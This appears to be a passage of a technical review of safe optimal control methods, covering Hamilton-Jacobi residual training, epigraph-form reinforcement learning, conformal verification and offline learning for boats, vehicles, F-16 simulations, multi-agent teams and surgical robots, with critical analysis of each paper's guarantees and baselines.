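Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai (2026) prove in *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* that, for residuals of this type, the largest residual on a grid bounds the largest error. They also prove that gradient descent on the grid values cannot get stuck at a wrong solution, though this guarantee does not extend to descent on a network's weights. They tested the approach in up to eight dimensions.

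In *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their method in up to 1,024 dimensions. Computing their residual takes two extra network evaluations per dimension at each point. The relative error was about 0.06 per cent, but they had built the network around the interactions between neighbouring variables in the test problem. Removing those interactions from a 256-dimensional version raised the error to 29 per cent.

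Kim, Kim and colleagues also note that the largest residual is hard to bound from random samples. The bound depends on the greatest distance between any point and its nearest sample, and with 22 inputs, halving that distance takes roughly 4 million times as many samples. *Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) describes a third approach, which generates touching functions during training and penalises the network where it fails the viscosity tests.

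Tayal and colleagues use the plain residual, so none of these guarantees covers their networks. Their evidence comes from running the learned policies.

### Three systems and three rival methods

The first system is a boat in a river, and its state is the boat's two position coordinates. The current is the same as in the canal studied by Altarovici and colleagues. Two round boulders with radii of 0.4 and 0.5 block parts of the river. The running cost and the final cost after two seconds are both the distance to an island.

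In the second system, a vehicle pursues an evader that moves at constant velocity among five round obstacles. Eight state variables describe the positions and motion of both. The pursuer controls its acceleration and turn rate, and its cost is the distance to the evader over one second.

The third system has five agents, each with its own goal, and any two must stay a minimum distance apart. Each agent's position and goal take four numbers, for a total of 20. The cost is the average distance to the goals over two seconds. A single network takes all 20 numbers as input and sets the velocities of all five agents.

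Tayal and colleagues compared their policies with three alternatives. The first is a planner that simulates 8,000 random action sequences, each 20 steps long, and combines them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. It adds 100 times the constraint violation to the cost. The second adds a safety filter that changes this planner's action as little as possible to keep the system safe. The third is a constrained version of soft actor-critic. The table gives the share of safe runs, followed by the average extra cost compared with Tayal and colleagues' policy.

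| Method | Boat | Pursuer | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayal and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling-based planner | 89%, +33% | 72%, +18% | 90%, +148% |
| Planner with safety filter | 100%, +51% | 100%, +42% | 100%, +192% |
| Constrained soft actor-critic | 76%, +7.5% | 66%, +101% | below 100%, +164% |

The filter was as safe as the learned policy but performed the task much less well, because it corrects the planner's actions without regard to the task. It kept the boat clear of the boulders, but the boat made slow progress towards the island. With five agents, the planner often ended in deadlock, with agents blocking one another far from their goals.

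The cost comparison includes only runs that stayed safe. For the boat, this excludes about a quarter of the actor-critic's runs, which may well have started from harder positions. The actor-critic's true cost disadvantage could therefore be larger or smaller than 7.5 per cent.

The actor-critic may also be a weak baseline. Tayal and colleagues describe it as a Lagrangian method, which would normally adjust its multiplier during training. But the reward in their appendix has a fixed penalty of 100 for being in a forbidden state, and a bonus of 100 for being close to the goal that is not part of the cost used in the comparison. As with the shelf robot, rewards that an agent can collect before it fails raise the penalty needed to keep it safe. A better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap. The paper also gives no results for repeated training runs, although in the chase experiments the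 outcome varied between runs of the same method.

### Comparison with a grid

The boat problem is small enough to solve on a grid, here with 210 points along each of the two position axes and the budget axis. The learned lowest costs had a mean squared error of 0.36 against the grid solution, or a typical error of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 14.76. For this calculation, both solutions assigned a value of 20 to unsafe states. Tayal and colleagues report that the two unsafe regions were identical, so these states added no error and lowered the average.

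This direct comparison with the grid solution's values is the best evidence that the network learned the right solution and not a zigzag. It covers only the two-dimensional system, because no grid solution exists for the other two.

Training took 122 minutes, compared with about 390 minutes for the grid. Tayal and colleagues take the grid time from an earlier paper, so the two times may come from different machines.

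### Checking the policy on 300,000 starting points

Tayal and colleagues measure how far a learned w can be trusted by adapting a check for learned safety values from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023). The check uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the errors on a fresh sample into a bound on future errors from the same source. It runs the policy without using the residual or assuming anything about the network.

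First, the designer chooses a level δ of at most 0 and accepts every pair of a state and a budget with w_θ(0, x, z) ≤ δ. The computer draws N accepted pairs at random, here 300,000, and simulates the policy from each one until time T. A run fails if it enters a forbidden state or exceeds its budget. If k runs fail, the designer looks for the smallest ε that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

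The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. So, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of all accepted pairs fail. Tayal and colleagues set β to 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the chance of being misled by an unlucky sample negligible.

With no failures in 300,000 runs, ε would be about 0.00008. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent, or ε = 0.001, allows about 195 failures, and a guarantee of 99 per cent allows about 2,650. If there are too many failures, the designer lowers δ, which rejects pairs close to the edge of the accepted set, and checks again. The formula strictly holds only if δ is chosen before sampling, but trying 1,000 levels multiplies the chance of a false guarantee by at most 1,000, to one in 10 million.

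Allowing a few failures in the sample can increase the share of the state space that is certified. Lin and Bansal applied the check to three vehicles that had to avoid one another. An earlier method, which allowed no failures, certified 56 per cent of the state space at a level of 99.999 per cent. Lowering the level to 99.974 per cent raised the certified share to 81 per cent.

A second check measures the error in the network's predicted cost. For each sampled state that the method considers safe, the error is the difference between the predicted cost and the cost the policy actually incurs, divided by the largest possible cost. This error is below the bound ψ for at least 99 per cent of such states, again with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

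| System | Correction δ | Share of accepted pairs that succeed | Cost bound ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0 | at least 99.9% | 0.136 |
| Pursuer | −0.04 | at least 99% | 0.137 |
| Five agents | −0.09 | at least 99.9% | 0.068 |

The boat needed no correction. Its ψ of 0.136 is less impressive, because the largest possible cost is at least 14.76, so the bound allows errors of 2 or more. A low ψ also can't show that the policy is close to optimal, although Tayal and colleagues take low values of δ and ψ as a sign that it is. If the network predicts a cost of 10 and its policy incurs a cost of 10, the error is zero even if a better policy would have incurred a cost of 5.

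### Where the guarantee stops

The safety guarantee is about the share of starting points that are safe, and the unsafe ones need not be spread evenly. If the 0.1 per cent of starting points from which the boat fails all lay around one dock, a boat that always set out from there would fail every time.

The guarantee also depends on how the computer drew the samples. If starting points in real use are up to 50 times as concentrated in some places as in the sample, the failure rate could be as high as 50 × 0.1 per cent, or 5 per cent. Because the simulated runs use the same model as the training, errors in the model don't show up as failures.

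The check also tests the policy with different budgets from those it has in use. It samples budgets from the whole accepted set, so most runs start with a larger budget than they need. In use, the agent searches for the smallest accepted budget, which puts it on the edge of that set. Random samples almost never land on the edge, where errors in w_θ matter most. In principle, a policy could fail at every point along the edge and still pass the check, though the test runs suggest that this did not happen here. A designer could fix the problem by sampling only states, running the policy with the budget it would have in use, and applying the same formula to the failures.

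Finally, the guarantee ends at time T. Tayal and colleagues also ran the pursuer for six seconds with the policy they had trained for one, restarting the one-second problem at every moment. In their example, the pursuer starts near an obstacle, follows the evader and avoids every collision. The check doesn't cover such a run. Even if each new second began from a state distributed like the samples, the permitted failure rate over six seconds would be six times as high, or 6 per cent. But the policy determines where each second begins, and it may lead to states that the samples hardly covered.

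The longer run probably worked because the pursuer is agile. At a speed of 1, it can stop in half a second, or swerve 0.2 sideways (the radius of an obstacle) in slightly less. So if it can no longer avoid a single obstacle, the collision will come well within the one-second horizon, and the network can learn to keep it out of that situation. A heavy vehicle with weak brakes could lose the ability to avoid a collision several seconds before impact. A value function trained with a one-second horizon would class its state as safe, just as a horizon of 0.5 did for the braking car at p = 0.6.

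## Learning by trial and error: a simulated F-16 and multi-agent tasks

Tayal and colleagues needed a formula for the dynamics to compute their residual, but many simulators don't offer a usable one. For example, an aircraft model may read its engine thrust from a lookup table, and a hopping robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) combines the epigraph method with deep reinforcement learning, where the agent only needs to run the simulator and observe the results. In the paper's tasks, the agent must bring a system into a goal region and keep it there without entering the forbidden set. The running cost is zero inside the goal region and positive outside it.

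### One policy for every budget

So and Fan split the problem into an inner and an outer problem. In the inner problem, they train a network to learn a policy π(x, z) that takes the state and the budget as inputs. The training minimises the larger of the worst violation and the overspend, which is the same quantity that defines w.

Each training run starts from a random state with a random budget between 0 and z_max, and every step reduces the budget by its cost. The policy concentrates on the task when the budget is small, because the overspend is then usually the larger quantity, and on safety when the budget is large.

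The outer problem is to find the smallest sufficient budget for each state. By the epigraph theorem, this budget is ϑ(x). So and Fan compute it by bisection for a large random set of states, then train another network, z*(x), to predict it from the state. The finished controller, π(x, z*(x)), needs no search while it runs.

The designer must choose z_max, which is easier than choosing a penalty because z_max is in units of cost. To set it, So and Fan run a few training iterations and take 1.5 times the highest cost seen. Early policies are usually worse than the best one, so this tends to be an overestimate, which does little harm.

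### Learning from the worst moment of a run

A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. So and Fan use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method of this kind that limits how far each update can change the policy. A second network, called the critic, estimates the expected result.

Ordinary PPO expects costs that add up. So and Fan replace the sum with the epigraph recursion, so the critic for a policy π estimates

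w^π(x, z) = E[ max{ g(x), w^π(x′, z − ℓ(x)) } ]

where E is the average over the policy's random actions and x′ is the next state. If g(x) exceeds the value of the next state, the worst moment is now, and nothing the agent does later can change the score. So and Fan prove a version of the policy gradient theorem in which actions count only up to that moment. For instance, once a car has passed its deepest point beyond the wall, its later actions have no effect on the score.

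Averaging is a problem because good outcomes can offset bad ones. Suppose the policy's last action leads with equal probability to a state with g = −1 or one with g = 1. The policy's value can then be 0, which counts as safe, even though half the runs fail. For this reason, So and Fan use random actions only for exploration. At the end of training, they fix the policy to its most likely action in each state and refit the critic to that deterministic policy.

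They also apply the sign-preserving discount, with γ = 0.97 per step in all their experiments. The F-16 simulation runs at 20 steps per second, so a crash five seconds ahead counts for about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. The discount shrinks the margin on an endless safe path to zero, so w is 0 for every sufficient budget. The bisection therefore has to find the budget at which w flattens out at 0, and a small error in the critic can shift that point considerably.

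### A budget for each state instead of one multiplier

With a safety limit of zero, the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian method can only rise. So and Fan point out that the slope of the violation term is proportional to λ, so the policy updates it drives grow as λ rises. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ prevents this but reduces the influence of the cost, which at λ = 99 is only 1 per cent of the original.

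Subtracting the budget z, a constant, from the cost does not change the cost's slope. Each update therefore follows the slope of either the violation or the cost, without rescaling it, and z only determines which one.

A single λ usually applies to every state, whereas each state has its own budget. If training includes some states from which a crash is unavoidable, the total violation never reaches zero and λ keeps rising for every state. No budget is sufficient for a state where a crash is unavoidable, but this doesn't change the budgets of other states.

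In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a car in traffic. During training, the size of the updates varied widely for two Lagrangian methods but stayed fairly steady for the epigraph method. Raising the initial multiplier from 4 to 6 increased the tracking cost of Lagrangian PPO without making it much safer, while tripling z_max had almost no effect on the epigraph method. In six vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which connect vehicle hardware to a simulated scene, the epigraph controller was safe every time, Lagrangian PPO twice and the other Lagrangian method four times. In one test where Lagrangian PPO was also safe, its tracking cost was less than half that of the epigraph controller. Yang and colleagues trained each controller once and compared them on a single run per test, so some of these differences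 could be luck.

### From a double integrator to an F-16

The epigraph form makes little difference on So and Fan's simplest test, the braking car with limits on both position and speed. Their method was safe from every sampled state in the viability kernel and always settled in the goal region, at an average cost of 1.285. A Lagrangian version of PPO and ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty of 10 did the same, at costs 2 per cent and 1 per cent higher respectively.

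It made much more difference for a simulated hopping robot with 12 state variables, which had to reach a given position without falling over. The epigraph policy was safe in 83 per cent of runs and settled in 84 per cent. The corresponding figures were 72 and 9 per cent for the Lagrangian method, and 68 and 66 per cent for PPO with a penalty of 1.

The largest test simulates an F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables and four controls. The jet has to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet while staying inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high.

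| Method | Safe runs | Runs that settle at the target altitude |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Epigraph, z = 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Epigraph, z = 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Epigraph, z = z*(x) | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The Lagrangian policy was about as safe as the epigraph policy but almost never did the task. Using a penalty can also be unreliable. Raising it from 1 to 10 eliminated every safe run, which So and Fan suspect happened because the large costs destabilised training.

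The second column includes runs that left the corridor and then settled at the right altitude. Given the totals, at least 67 per cent of runs with z*(x) must have both stayed in the corridor and settled at the right altitude, compared with at least 40 per cent for PPO with a penalty of 1.

The starting states came from a rough box that may include states from which no controller can stay safe, so even a perfect controller might not reach 100 per cent. But the policy with z = 1.8 stayed safe in 85.6 per cent of runs, so the final controller failed in at least some cases where safety was possible. So and Fan attribute these failures to errors in the network for z*. A budget that is slightly too low makes the policy violate the constraint slightly, as happened for the boat with z = 0.5 at the gate.

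A fixed budget of zero did nearly as well as the tailored one, so most of the improvement over PPO came from training on the larger of the two quantities. The outer problem added about three percentage points of safety.

### Separate critics for cost and safety

So and Fan's critic learns w as a single function. Later methods train two critics: a constraint value V^g, the worst future value of g, and a cost value V^ℓ, the total future cost. For a fixed deterministic policy π, combining them is exact:

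w^π(x, z) = max{ V^g(x), V^ℓ(x) − z }

Both numbers describe the same run, so the larger is its score. If the policy takes z as an input, the critics have to as well.

The formula no longer holds if each critic describes its own best policy. For example, when the boat is one move before the gate, at y = 0.5, the safest position within reach is 1.5, where g = −0.5. The lowest-cost position is 0, which has zero cost but is in the middle of the rocks. Combining these two values gives max{−0.5, 0 − z}, which is at most 0 for any budget z ≥ 0, so the boat appears to have a safe plan with zero cost. The lowest cost of a safe plan is actually 1. In general, the maximum of two separate minima never exceeds the minimum of the maximum, so separately optimised critics give only a lower bound on w and can make a budget look sufficient when no safe plan meets it.

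Methods with two critics avoid this error as long as both critics evaluate the agent's current policy. Def-MARL, introduced in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, does this for teams of robots. During training, one cost critic uses information from the whole team, while each agent has a constraint critic that uses only what that agent can observe. Once deployed, each agent searches for the smallest cost budget z at which its constraint critic predicts safety. In theory, the team should then adopt the largest of these budgets, but in tests the agents did about as well without communicating them.

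The constraint critic makes errors, so Def-MARL leaves a gap between the values of safe and unsafe states and requires a predicted value of at most −ξ instead of 0. On a task in which three agents form a line, raising ξ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of agents that stayed safe from 93.4 to 100 per cent, but also raised the cost by about a quarter.

A policy trained with eight agents controlled 512, with 99.5 per cent of agents safe. This rate is per agent, so two or three of the 512 still violate the constraint in a typical run. With three real drones that had to pass through a narrow corridor, Def-MARL succeeded in all 16 trials. A central planner that optimised the drones' paths as they flew never succeeded, because it left some drones behind. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal, the planner succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials.

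### Does the policy need to know its budget?

On an optimal path, the state determines the budget. The agent starts with z = ϑ(x₀) and subtracts the first step's cost, ℓ(x₀, u₀). By dynamic programming, the remainder is the lowest cost from the next state, ϑ(x₁), and the same holds at every later step. (With discounting, the agent also divides the remainder by γ.) For example, the braking car reaches its switching point with 1/6 left, which is the value of ϑ there. A policy that depends only on the state can therefore, in principle, be optimal.

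So and Fan's final controller also depends only on the state, because z*(x) gives the budget. The practical choice is between training a family of policies to pick from and training just one.

A family of policies with different budgets z is useful when training is imperfect, because one of them may work well even if the most aggressive is unsafe. The hopping robot should be able to reach its goal safely even if it ignores the constraint, but the most aggressive learned policy, with z = 0, toppled over. With z = 0.75 the robot reached the goal upright, and with z = 2.8 it stayed upright but moved slowly and overshot.

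The disadvantage is that one network has to learn many behaviours, most of which the agent will never use. Wang and colleagues argue that random budgets also make training noisy, since the same state calls for different actions from one run to the next. They also object to the search during deployment, though it can be fast. In the driving tests, bisection took about 2.5 of the 50 milliseconds the controller had for each step.

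### Continuous time without a known model

Wang and colleagues train a single policy without z for teams of agents that make decisions at irregular intervals. Their method, EPI, combines trial and error with the HJB equation. EPI doesn't assume a known model, so one network learns to predict the next state and another the running cost, both from observed transitions. These predictions can then replace f and ℓ in the HJB residual.

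The two critics depend only on the state, so the outer problem can be solved directly. If V^g(x) ≤ 0, meaning the constraint critic predicts safety, the smallest sufficient budget is V^ℓ(x). Otherwise no budget is enough, and the method uses an upper limit. In the safe case, the combined value at budget V^ℓ(x) is 0 and the cost term is the larger one, so the policy update depends only on cost until V^g reaches 0. This agrees with the theory, in which the car accelerates fully until it reaches the edge of the kernel, but it leaves no safety margin for errors in V^g.

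Training the critics combines three losses. The first is the squared residual of the HJB equation for w.

The second makes up for the final values that an infinite-horizon problem lacks. EPI follows the current policy from each state, records the largest constraint value and the discounted cost along the way, and fits the combined critic to

max{ largest g on the run, discounted cost − z* }

Runs last 50 or 100 steps, so the target can miss a violation that would come later. As written, this loss also adjusts only the critic whose term is larger. If the constraint critic rates a state as safe but the run ends in a collision, the loss raises the cost critic's estimate and doesn't correct the constraint critic. The paper's pseudocode lists separate losses for the two critics, which would avoid this second problem.

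The third loss trains the slopes of the value function, since the policy update depends on them. The slope at one state should equal the slope of the immediate cost plus the slope at the next state, carried back through the learned dynamics. This is right for a cost that adds up over time. Where the constraint term is larger, the printed formula also adds up the slopes of g, which would suit a penalty on the total violation. But the constraint term measures the worst violation, which happens at one moment, so its slope should come from that moment alone.

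### A discount missing from the definition

Wang and colleagues define w as the larger of the worst future g and the discounted cost minus z, with no discount on g. Their recursion is

w(x, z) = min over u of max{ worst g over the next h units of time, γʰ w(x′, z′) }

where x′ and z′ are the state and budget after time h. The factor γʰ multiplies everything in the later value, including later violations. It enters the derivation at a step marked "≈", inside a maximum, where it multiplies only the cost term. In the next line the authors move it outside that maximum, although the violation term does not contain it. A violation of size 1 that comes 100 time units from now has the value 1 under the definition and 0.37 under the recursion, with their γ of 0.99.

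The recursion preserves the sign of w, as the sign-preserving discount did for S, so ϑ(x) is still the smallest z with w ≤ 0, given that some schedule attains the minimum. But it changes the magnitudes, which changes some decisions. Under the recursion, an agent that can't avoid a violation prefers one of size 2 in 100 time units, which is discounted to 0.73, to one of size 1 now. The definition gives the opposite ranking. The recursion also reduces the safety margin on an endless path to 0, whereas the definition preserves it.

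It is better to change the definition, because without any discount on g the equation would again have many solutions, like the undiscounted equation for S. The definition by So and Fan also discounts g, to match their recursion. The convergence proof by Wang and colleagues uses another recursion, from Fisac and colleagues, which averages in the present value of g and can change signs.

The mismatch probably mattered little in the experiments. If decisions are about 0.1 time units apart, as in the original version of one of the simulators, 50 steps cover five time units, and the discount reduces the last violation by only 5 per cent. The rollout target, which leaves g undiscounted, and the residual, which discounts it, then define nearly the same function.

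### Multi-agent benchmarks and ablations

Wang and colleagues tested EPI on two sets of simulated tasks. In one, two or three agents move in two dimensions to reach targets, form a line or chase prey without colliding. In the other, several agents each control some of the joints of a running robot that must keep clear of walls. They compared EPI with two Lagrangian algorithms, a trust-region algorithm called MACPO, a method based on control barrier functions, and an epigraph method that follows Def-MARL. EPI had nearly the lowest cost and the lowest rate of violations in every scenario. MACPO's agents tended to be too cautious and sometimes retreated into corners, and the Def-MARL variant often got stuck in poor solutions.

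Results for Lagrangian baselines in this field need careful interpretation. The Def-MARL study found that the official code for one of the two, MAPPO-Lagrangian, updates its multiplier with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷, so the multiplier's initial value largely determines the result and the method behaves much like a fixed penalty.

It is also unclear how much of EPI's advantage comes from the epigraph form. Wang and colleagues gave every baseline the same residual loss to isolate how each method handles safety. But in their ablations, removing this loss from EPI had only a minor effect, while removing either the rollout target or the slope training made performance much worse. They mention no slope training for the baselines, so slope training could account for part of the gap.

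A more direct test compared EPI with a version that samples the budget z at random and gives it to the policy and critics. On three tasks, EPI earned more reward and varied less between training runs. This supports the case against random budgets, at least for small teams and irregular time steps. However, Def-MARL trained stably with random budgets in its own experiments, where time steps were fixed.

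The choice of z still matters during training. When Wang and colleagues trained EPI with budgets below z*, violations rose sharply and the cost fell only slightly. Budgets above z* reduced violations and raised the cost. If the policy takes z as an input, the designer can change z after training, but with EPI the designer would have to retrain.

One test of the learned values used two masses on springs, where the first may not move more than 0.02 past the second. EPI closely matched a reference solution, while a version that added the constraint to the cost as a penalty produced values about 20 times too large and erratic actions. However, the reference is the best controller for the unconstrained problem with a safety filter added, not the constrained optimum. The filter is supposed to change the forces whenever the masses approach their limit too fast. But the constraint is on positions,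 and the forces directly affect only speeds, as with the car's brakes. In the printed formula, the forces therefore have a coefficient of zero, and the correction would require dividing by zero. The match shows that EPI learned the cost well, but not that it learned where ϑ becomes infinite.

### A surgeon and a robot holding one instrument

In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) compared a Def-MARL-style method with two penalty methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO. In their simulation, a human and a robot pushed the same instrument along a path and around an obstacle. The robot trained with a simulated partner, which was either a fixed rule that pulled the instrument along the path or a second policy that learned at the same time.

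The epigraph method was the safest and often the least accurate. After training with a learning partner on a sphere, the policies were tested on a cube in a shifted position. rMAPPO's instrument overlapped the cube in 1.1 per cent of time steps, while the epigraph method's instrument never touched it. But its instrument stayed within a centimetre of the path in only 3 per cent of steps, compared with 30 per cent for rMAPPO.

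The constraint doesn't seem to be the main reason for these wide detours. The method's required safety margin adds less than a millimetre of clearance. On the original sphere, the same method stayed close to the path in 80 per cent of steps after training with the fixed rule, but in only 3 per cent after training with a learning partner. Both penalty methods also tracked the path less well with a learning partner, but the drop was smaller.

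Two people using a hand-held device then replaced the simulated partner. The epigraph policies completed all 20 of their runs without a collision. The one trained with the fixed rule was also the fastest of the six policies tested, averaging 543 steps. The two penalty policies trained with that rule overlapped the obstacle in about 2 per cent of steps. Zhang and colleagues present this as a feasibility test because it involved one task and the same two people whose movements they had used to calibrate the device.

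## Learning from recorded data: EpiFlow

The methods above need either a formula for the dynamics or a simulator in which the agent can crash without harm. The operator of a real machine may have neither, but often has recordings of its past behavior. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of such recordings, with no new trials. In *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal and Tayal (2026) present EpiFlow, an offline method that learns the auxiliary function w from the recordings, uses w to find the smallest sufficient budget in each state, and trains a policy to act on that budget.

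### Recorded steps and invented budgets

Each record describes one step: the state x, the action u, the cost ℓ(x), the constraint value g(x) and the next state x′. EpiFlow uses the recursion that So and Fan used with a simulator:

w(x, z) = max{ g(x), γ min over u of w(x′, z′) }, with z′ = (z − ℓ(x))/γ

The recordings contain no budgets, and none are needed because the budget doesn't affect how the system moves. For each recorded step, the computer draws a budget z at random from a fixed range and calculates z′. The same step can therefore be used to train the network on many budgets.

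One network, Q(x, z, u), estimates the value of taking action u. Training fits it to the target max{g(x), γ w(x′, z′)}. A second network, w(x, z), should equal the lowest value of Q over all actions, but taking this minimum causes problems.

### Actions missing from the recordings

A neural network outputs an estimate for every action, including actions that don't appear in the recordings. Some of these estimates will be too low by chance, and taking the minimum over all actions selects those. An agent learning in a simulator would try the action, observe the bad result and correct the estimate. With fixed recordings, the error stays, and the recursion spreads it to earlier states.

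EpiFlow avoids the problem by evaluating Q only at recorded actions. It fits w to those values by expectile regression, a version of least squares that gives the squared error weight τ where Q is below w and 1 − τ where Q is above it. With τ = 0.5, w is the average of Q over the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, w approaches the lowest of those Q values. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same regression to learn a safety value from recordings of extreme driving.

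EpiFlow sets τ to 0.9. Suppose two actions appear equally often in the recordings from some state, with values of 0 and 1, where lower is better. The average is 0.5, while the expectile is 0.1, much closer to the better action's value. But if the better action makes up only 5 per cent of the records, the expectile is 0.68. A safe action that seldom appears in the recordings therefore has little influence on w.

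The recordings also limit what the agent can consider safe. If the drivers of the braking car never braked at more than half the maximum rate, the shortest stopping distance in the data is v² instead of v²/2. At v = 1, the apparent edge of the viability kernel then moves from p = 0.5 back to p = 0.

### A solution that ignores the budget

When Tayal and Tayal trained w with the recursion alone, the network hardly used z. In a boat task, maps of w looked nearly the same for budgets from 0 to 49. Searching for the smallest sufficient budget then becomes meaningless, because a state that passes with one budget passes with all of them. The policy also suffers, because a Q that depends only on safety gives the agent no reason to lower its cost.

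Tayal and Tayal explain that the recursion does not explicitly force w to depend on z. The problem is in fact more basic than poor training. Let S be the safety value with the sign-preserving discount, which satisfies S(x) = max{g(x), γ min over u of S(x′)}. Now substitute w(x, z) = S(x) into the recursion for w. The right-hand side becomes

max{ g(x), γ min over u of S(x′) } = S(x)

The budget no longer appears, and the recursion holds exactly. This is true for any dynamics, costs and recordings, so more data or a larger network would not rule out the solution.

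For example, suppose a robot stands in a safe place with g = −1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, its total cost is 10, and the correct function is w(z) = max{10 − z, 0}. At z = 5, the next budget is 4.44, where w is 5.56, and 0.9 × 5.56 = 5 = w(5), so the recursion holds. But the function that equals 0 for every z also satisfies the recursion, because max{−1, 0.9 × 0} = 0, and it wrongly implies that the robot could stand there forever with a budget of 0.

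The function max{a(10 − z), 0} satisfies the recursion for every a ≥ 0, and the collapse is the case a = 0. Every positive a gives the correct budget of 10, but a small a makes the budget sensitive to errors in the network. With a = 0.01, an error of 0.1 can shift the apparent budget by 10.

In the problem with an end time, the budget z enters through the final value max{φ(x) − z, g(x)}. An endless task has no final value, so the dependence on z must come from the starting guess. Repeated sweeps from w = 0 never introduce z, but sweeps from w = −z give max{−1, 1 − z}, then max{−0.9, 1.9 − z}, and eventually the correct function. The budget shortfall grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which exactly cancels the discount.

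Tayal and Tayal say that arguments like those of Fisac and colleagues can establish convergence. Those arguments concern bounded functions, as does the uniqueness proof by El-Hajj and colleagues for the sign-preserving discount. But the true w is unbounded, because it rises without limit as the budget falls. If g is bounded, so is S, and the standard argument then shows that S is the only bounded solution of this recursion and that sweeps from any bounded guess converge to S, which ignores z.

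Limiting budgets to a finite range can make the problem worse. At z = 0, the robot's next budget is −1.11. If an implementation clipped this to the lower end of the range, say 0, the recursion would become w(0) = 0.9 w(0), so w(0) would have to be 0. The collapse would then spread from there to every other budget.

The continuous-time equation has the same gap. An ICML version of the work, *Bridging Safety and Performance in Autonomous Systems using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method as approximating the solution of an HJB equation from fixed data. But for a function that does not depend on z, the ∂w/∂z term vanishes, leaving the equation for the discounted S.

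The recursion lacks a growth condition requiring w to rise by one unit for every unit that z falls once the budget is small. If costs and g are bounded, the true w is the only solution that stays within some fixed distance of max{−z, 0}. Any two functions that do so differ by a bounded amount, so the contraction argument applies to their difference.

### What a lower bound restores

Tayal and Tayal repair the collapse with a bound. Let V^ℓ(x) be the lowest total cost from x if the agent ignores the constraint. No policy can cost less than V^ℓ or be safer than S, so

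w(x, z) ≥ max{ V^ℓ(x) − z, S(x) }

EpiFlow trains separate networks for V^ℓ and S on the same recordings, using the same expectile regression. It then adds a penalty to the training loss wherever w falls below the bound.

For the standing robot, V^ℓ is 10, so w must be at least 5 at z = 5. This excludes the collapsed solution and every solution with a < 1. Solutions with a > 1 remain, but they give the correct budget.

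The bound does the same in general. Suppose a function W satisfies both the recursion and the bound at every state and budget, and consider the path from (x, z) that always takes the action with the lowest W. The recursion implies that W(x, z) is at least γⁿ W(xₙ, zₙ) after n steps, and the bound implies that this is at least γⁿ V^ℓ(xₙ) − γⁿ zₙ. Since γⁿ zₙ is the original budget minus the discounted costs incurred so far, the last expression tends to the total cost of the path minus z. The recursion also implies that W(x, z) is at least γᵗg(xₜ) at every step. So W is never below the true w, and it never accepts a pair that is unsafe or over budget.

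A trained network satisfies the bound only approximately, and only for budgets in the sampled range. The bound also gives little direct help where safe plans have a much higher cost than unsafe ones. Suppose a route through rocks has a cost of 10 and the safe detour has a cost of 20. With a budget of 15, the bound allows w to be 0 at the start, although no safe plan fits that budget. The shortfall appears only further along the detour, where the remaining budget is less than the cost of even the lowest-cost route to the goal. The recursion has to carry that information back one step at a time.

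The penalty weight λ therefore matters. In the boat task, λ = 0.1 was too small, and the network predicted better performance than the boat could achieve. Larger weights shrank the region the network classified as feasible and could make w deviate from the recursion. Tayal and Tayal use 0.25 and suggest trying values between 0.1 and 0.5 while checking how much w varies with z.

### A threshold at exactly zero

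The search for a budget has a problem even when the solution is correct. As in So and Fan's method, the discount shrinks g to 0 along an endless path, so w is never negative and equals 0 for every feasible pair.

EpiFlow's binary search for the budget therefore has to find the corner where w goes from falling to flat. If the network overestimates w by 0.1, no budget passes, and a safe state looks unsafe. If it underestimates w by 0.1, the budget comes out too small, and some doomed states look safe, because with g = 10 on forbidden states and γ = 0.99, a violation more than 458 steps ahead has a value below 0.1.

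Expectile regression makes the exact solution stricter still. In the state with two equally common actions, one feasible with a value of 0 and the other over budget by 1, the expectile is 0.1, so the search rejects the budget even though the recordings contain a feasible action. Because no value is negative, the expectile can be 0 only if every recorded action has a value of 0, and the same applies at each later state. With a perfectly trained network, the search would therefore accept only budgets large enough for the recorded behaviour with the highest cost, and only in states where all the recorded behaviour stays safe.

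The policies in the experiments do much better than that, probably in part because the networks never reach the exact solution. A negative value on a safe path shrinks towards 0 only by a factor of γ per sweep. EpiFlow slows this further by computing its targets from a copy of the network that moves 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current network at each update. If everything else fitted perfectly, a value of −1 would still be about −0.37 after 100,000 updates. These negative values allow the search to find a crossing, but they reflect unfinished training and are a poor measure of how far the agent is from danger. Tayal and Tayal report that w decreased with the budget regularly enough for the search to work, although the network's design does not guarantee this.

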